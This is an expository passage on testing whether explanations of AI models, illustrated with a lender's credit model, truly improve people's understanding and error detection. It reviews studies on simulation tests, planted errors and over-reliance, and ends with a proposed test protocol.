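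*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items. They wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of the items work, in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. This overconfidence, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was greater for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later studies also found it in children and experts.

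An account of how a lender's model works describes a mechanism, so readers are especially likely to overrate their understanding of it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests one reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to connect a phone to it, not learn about radio waves. Similarly, a loan officer who can enter an application and read the score may sincerely tell the bank that they understand the model. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

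Making readers write out an explanation before they rate their own understanding would lower their ratings, but might not make the ratings more informative. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes people's illusion of understanding. An auditor who lowers their rating after writing about the lender's model may therefore have become humbler without finding out what they had misunderstood.

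*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) points out that a correct answer does not by itself show that the reader has understood, because the reader may have rehearsed it. A good test therefore needs new cases and a score to compare the reader's with.

### Four tests and a subtraction

Speith and colleagues' six abilities help a tester decide what to ask for, and researchers have four main ways of asking.

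| Test | What the reader does in the loan example | What success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation test | Predicts the model's decisions on new applications | The reader can anticipate the model | The reader may be using common sense about lending |
| Altered-case question | Says what the model would do if one refused applicant had no missed payments | The reader knows what this result depends on | The reader may be lost with a very different applicant |
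| Planted error | Looks for faults that the tester has put into the data, the model or its results | The reader notices when something is wrong | Other kinds of fault may still escape the reader |
| Final decision | Upholds or overturns the model's result | The explanation helps with the real job | The reader may be right only because the model usually is |

All four can produce impressive scores that owe nothing to the explanation. The figure that matters is the gain:

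gain = performance with the explanation − performance without it

If auditors correctly predict 80 per cent of the lender's decisions with an attribution chart, and similar auditors predict 80 per cent without one, the chart's gain is zero. A tester can measure the same people before and after they see the explanation, or compare a group that sees it with one that doesn't. The first method needs fewer people, but they may improve through practice alone. Performance can also be measured in several ways, such as errors caught or correct decisions made, and an explanation may raise one measure while lowering another.

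Questions about altered cases should let the reader answer "I can't tell from this". The people Xuan and colleagues interviewed readily invented answers that their explanations did not contain, and a test that forces readers to guess can't distinguish those who do this from those who know what the explanation doesn't cover.

### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first simulation tests designed to isolate the effect of explanations. In 2,166 answers, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of two kinds of neural network. One kind classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to estimate whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

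In the forward version of the test, a student studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual version, the student saw an input and the network's prediction, then predicted the network's output for an edited copy of the input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

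The researchers blocked two shortcuts. LIME's explanations reveal the network's prediction, so the forward test never used an explained example as a question. The networks were also wrong on half of the test inputs, so a student who just worked out the right answer would predict the network's output no better than chance.

Without explanations, the students were right about 71 per cent of the time on the census records and 63 per cent on the reviews. LIME raised the census figure by 11 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 20, but raised the reviews figure by only 1. A method that compared each input with a similar known case added nearly 10 points on the counterfactual test but had no reliable effect on the forward test. Combining four methods in one display added 0.3 points on the census records, although the students rated this display among the best. Their ratings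 generally did not predict whether they would answer correctly, so a tester can't use ratings instead of a test. The samples were small, so some of the other methods may have helped a little.

A true explanation may not help if it doesn't cover the case the reader has to predict. In one example, a network had judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that judgment. In the edited copy, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed too. The condition no longer applied, so it did not help the students predict that the network would now judge the sentence negative. Only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right after the students had seen explanations of various kinds.

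High scores can also mislead. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, warns that if a model is usually right, an "explanation" that just teaches the subject will help people predict the model's answers, even if the method that wrote it had no information about the model's internals. So a simulation test can't replace the faithfulness checks that researchers make first. The benchmark's remedy is to test on a different kind of case from the ones explained. For example, a lender could explain decisions about loan applicants who are employees, then ask readers to predict decisions about self-employed applicants.

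### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

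People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model did, even though participants would have done better on average by following the advice exactly.

The more worrying result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this figure in the formula corrected the prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to a tenth to match the rest of the country, gave the same result.

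The researchers suspect that the formula gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the odd apartment, and the later experiments support this. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than before. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the visible and hidden formulas nearly disappeared. Designers can easily add a short warning like this. If the researchers are right, a loan officer could also pass a simulation test and still approve the model's strangest results.

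Training in machine learning does not remove the problem. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company use one of two tools to examine a model of people's incomes. The researchers had doctored the census data behind the model, for instance by changing the ages of 10 per cent of high earners to 38, the average, so that the charts showed a spike at that age. Four of the eleven noticed something odd about the spike. One participant remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

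On average, the participants found 2.5 of six issues, most of which the researchers had planted. Any sign of confusion or suspicion about an issue counted as finding it. Yet the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were popular or publicly available.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, the researchers showed about half of the participants charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the rest that the model was reasonable. But they were just as confident in the explanations, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and rated the model about as ready for use. More experienced participants were somewhat harder to fool. Kaur and colleagues showed that experts misread the charts. But neither study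 had a group that worked without the tools, so they could not say whether the charts made experts better or worse at finding faults.

### A stand-in task can give the wrong answer

Most of these tests ask people to pay attention to the model, but in real work people have a decision to make and may hardly look at the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues measured how much this matters. They showed people pictures of meals with a simulated AI's advice on whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time and explained its advice with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

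In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions about meals, as a proxy for the real task of judging the meals themselves. They scored the same whether the AI explained its decisions by showing similar meals or by listing ingredients, and 62 per cent said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar meals. In the second experiment, 102 other people did the real task, and 63 per cent of those who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the AI that listed ingredients. A designer who relied on the proxy would have chosen the explanation that people doing the real task liked less.

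The users' own preference was no better a guide. People judged 46 per cent of the meals correctly with no AI, 68 per cent with its advice alone, and 74 per cent with advice and an explanation. Explanations that showed similar meals and those that showed ingredients worked about equally well overall. But when the AI was wrong, people were right 63 per cent of the time with similar meals and 48 per cent with ingredients, even though they had said they trusted the ingredient explanations more.

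Buçinca and colleagues then asked eleven people to think aloud while doing the real task, and their preferences again matched those from the proxy task. Talking about the explanations probably made the participants think harder about them. Asking an auditor to talk through an audit may therefore make the auditor more careful during the test than on the job.

These results are a stronger objection to simulation tests for some readers than for others. A regulator has to anticipate how a lender's model will treat next year's applicants, so predicting the model is part of the regulator's decision. A judge reviewing one loan refusal doesn't have to predict anything, and we could infer little about the ruling from a good score on a simulation test.

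### Tests with people who do the job

Much of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether auditors, lawyers, supervisors or finance staff have understood an explanation. Related work includes the exercise in which Górski saw lawyers struggle with highlighted words, and the auditing game, which tested whether teams could find a hidden objective but not whether anyone understood their reports.

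*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a fraud-detection study, comes closest. In it, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, decided whether cases were risky. Their 3,735 reviews covered four public datasets and one of real financial transactions. Participants always saw the model's score, either alone or with one of eight versions of the kind of chart SHAP produces. The versions differed in what they substituted for a missing fact.

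None of the eight versions, including the one people found clearest, reliably made people more accurate. Three of them raised the odds of someone reporting greater confidence by 49 to 58 per cent. Common measures of an explanation's quality, such as faithfulness and sparsity, did not predict which charts people would find clear.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk that such charts will make analysts rely too much on the model. That may be right, but greater confidence doesn't prove that people accepted more bad advice, and the accuracy figures combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. The estimates are also too uncertain to rule out a modest gain or loss. Even so, the study gives a bank no evidence that buying any of these charts would improve its analysts' decisions.

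Other researchers have asked professionals what they want. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that any system must meet, and ease of understanding as what decides whether people adopt it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 people with experience of developing or using AI. These interviewees needed to know how a system "fails and misleads" as much as how it works, and only about half always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Such interviews can't show whether anyone has understood, but the second set gives a good reason to test professionals on a system's failures.

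A bank or regulator could borrow the designs of some recent experiments. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which a language model was used to plant 36 errors in an AI-written research paper, and machine-learning researchers had an hour to find them. One group worked with the paper and its code but no AI tools, while another had help from an AI audit agent. Both groups had to give the location of each error they reported and explain it. This requirement is stricter than giving credit for any suspicion, and closer to what a client expects from an auditor.

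Two experiments use loan applications. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compares six groups. One has no AI, one sees only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the other four also get different kinds of explanation. Comparing these groups separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice, which a two-group design can confuse. Each person decides eight practice cases and eight real ones, and the AI is wrong in some of them. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people first judge each applicant without the AI, so the researchers can see who changes their mind after using it.

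### When accuracy rises and error detection falls

Suppose the lender's senior staff review 100 of the model's results, 20 of which are wrong. Without an explanation, they catch 12 of the errors but also reject 16 sound results. With an explanation, they catch 7 errors and reject 4 sound results.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 7 (35%) | −25 points |
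| Sound results accepted, out of 80 | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) | +15 points |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 83 | +7 points |

The explanation has mainly made the staff more willing to agree with the model, though the lender could truthfully advertise that it raises accuracy from 76 to 83 per cent. Someone who accepted every result without looking would be right 80 per cent of the time, which is already better than the staff did without the explanation.

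The comparison also gets more flattering as the model improves. If the model is wrong in a share e of cases, and the staff catch errors and accept sound results at the same rates as before, the gain in overall accuracy is

0.15 × (1 − e) − 0.25 × e = 0.15 − 0.40 × e

At an error rate of 20 per cent this is 7 points, and at 5 per cent it is 13. The staff miss 65 per cent of the errors at either rate. A test should therefore report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does. Its participants answer questions from the American law school admission test with an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time, and the researchers measure how often people agree with the AI when it is right and how often they recover when it is wrong.

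The explanation leads to 5 more missed errors and 12 fewer wrongful rejections. It therefore does more good than harm only if a missed error is less than 2.4 times (12 ÷ 5) as bad as a wrongful rejection.

An employee who sorts fraud alerts should probably accept it. Each sound alert they reject may let a thief keep the money, while a mistaken alert they accept delays the payment of an honest customer, who will soon phone to complain and can have it released the same day.

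An auditor should reject the explanation, because the job is to find errors and wrongly questioning a result only leads to some further checking. A judge should reject it too, since an applicant may have no other remedy if the judge misses an error. So should a regulator who has allowed the model on condition that people review its results, because the regulator was counting on those people to catch 12 errors in 20, and with the explanation they catch only 7. The explanation is also bad for the applicant, who only has to write a letter to contest a sound refusal but loses the loan by failing to spot a wrong one.

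### A test protocol

The following protocol uses the lender's senior staff as its example, but would suit other readers with small changes.

1. **Recruit real members of the audience.** Results from students don't carry over to judges or bank staff, who know different things and have different habits. One person in each group is too few, because a difference between 12 and 7 errors out of 20 could easily be luck. Ten people in each group would review 200 errors between them, which is enough to detect a difference that large unless most of them miss the same errors.

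2. **Give them their real decision.** The staff should uphold or overturn the model's results, with the files and the time they normally have, and without thinking aloud. The tester has to know the right answers, so the cases should be closed ones whose errors have since come to light, or ones with planted errors. For judges, the tester could build a model that uses the applicant's district in some cases and not in others, and ask whether the district affected each refusal. Nobody should tell participants how many errors there are. They may still look harder than they would at work, so the results are likely to be a little optimistic.

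3. **Include a group without the explanation.** Chance should decide who joins which group. Everyone should see the same cases and the same results from the model, so that only the explanation differs.

4. **Include a group with a misleading explanation.** The tester could swap the labels on the chart, as Kaur and colleagues did, or attach an explanation that blames missed payments to a file that shows none. If this group makes the same decisions with the same confidence as the group with the real explanation, the staff are responding to the presence of a chart and not to its content. The tester should also count how many people report the contradiction. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones. The tester must tell this group the truth afterwards,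 and must never use its decisions on live applications.

5. **Set the pass mark beforehand.** Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists register their plans before a study as a way to expose illusions of understanding, and the same precaution stops a lender from choosing whichever figure came out best. For these staff, the mark might be that people with the explanation catch at least 14 errors in 20, catch at least 2 more than the group without it, and wrongly reject no more than 8 of the 80 sound results. The person who answers for the decision should set these numbers, since they express how bad each kind of mistake is.

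The explanation in the example would fail on the first two conditions, even though it raised overall accuracy by 7 points. The lender could then add a warning about unusual applicants, or have staff record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and rerun the test with new cases and new people. It should also repeat the test after retraining the model, because staff who have learned where the old version goes wrong may look for the new version's errors in the wrong places.
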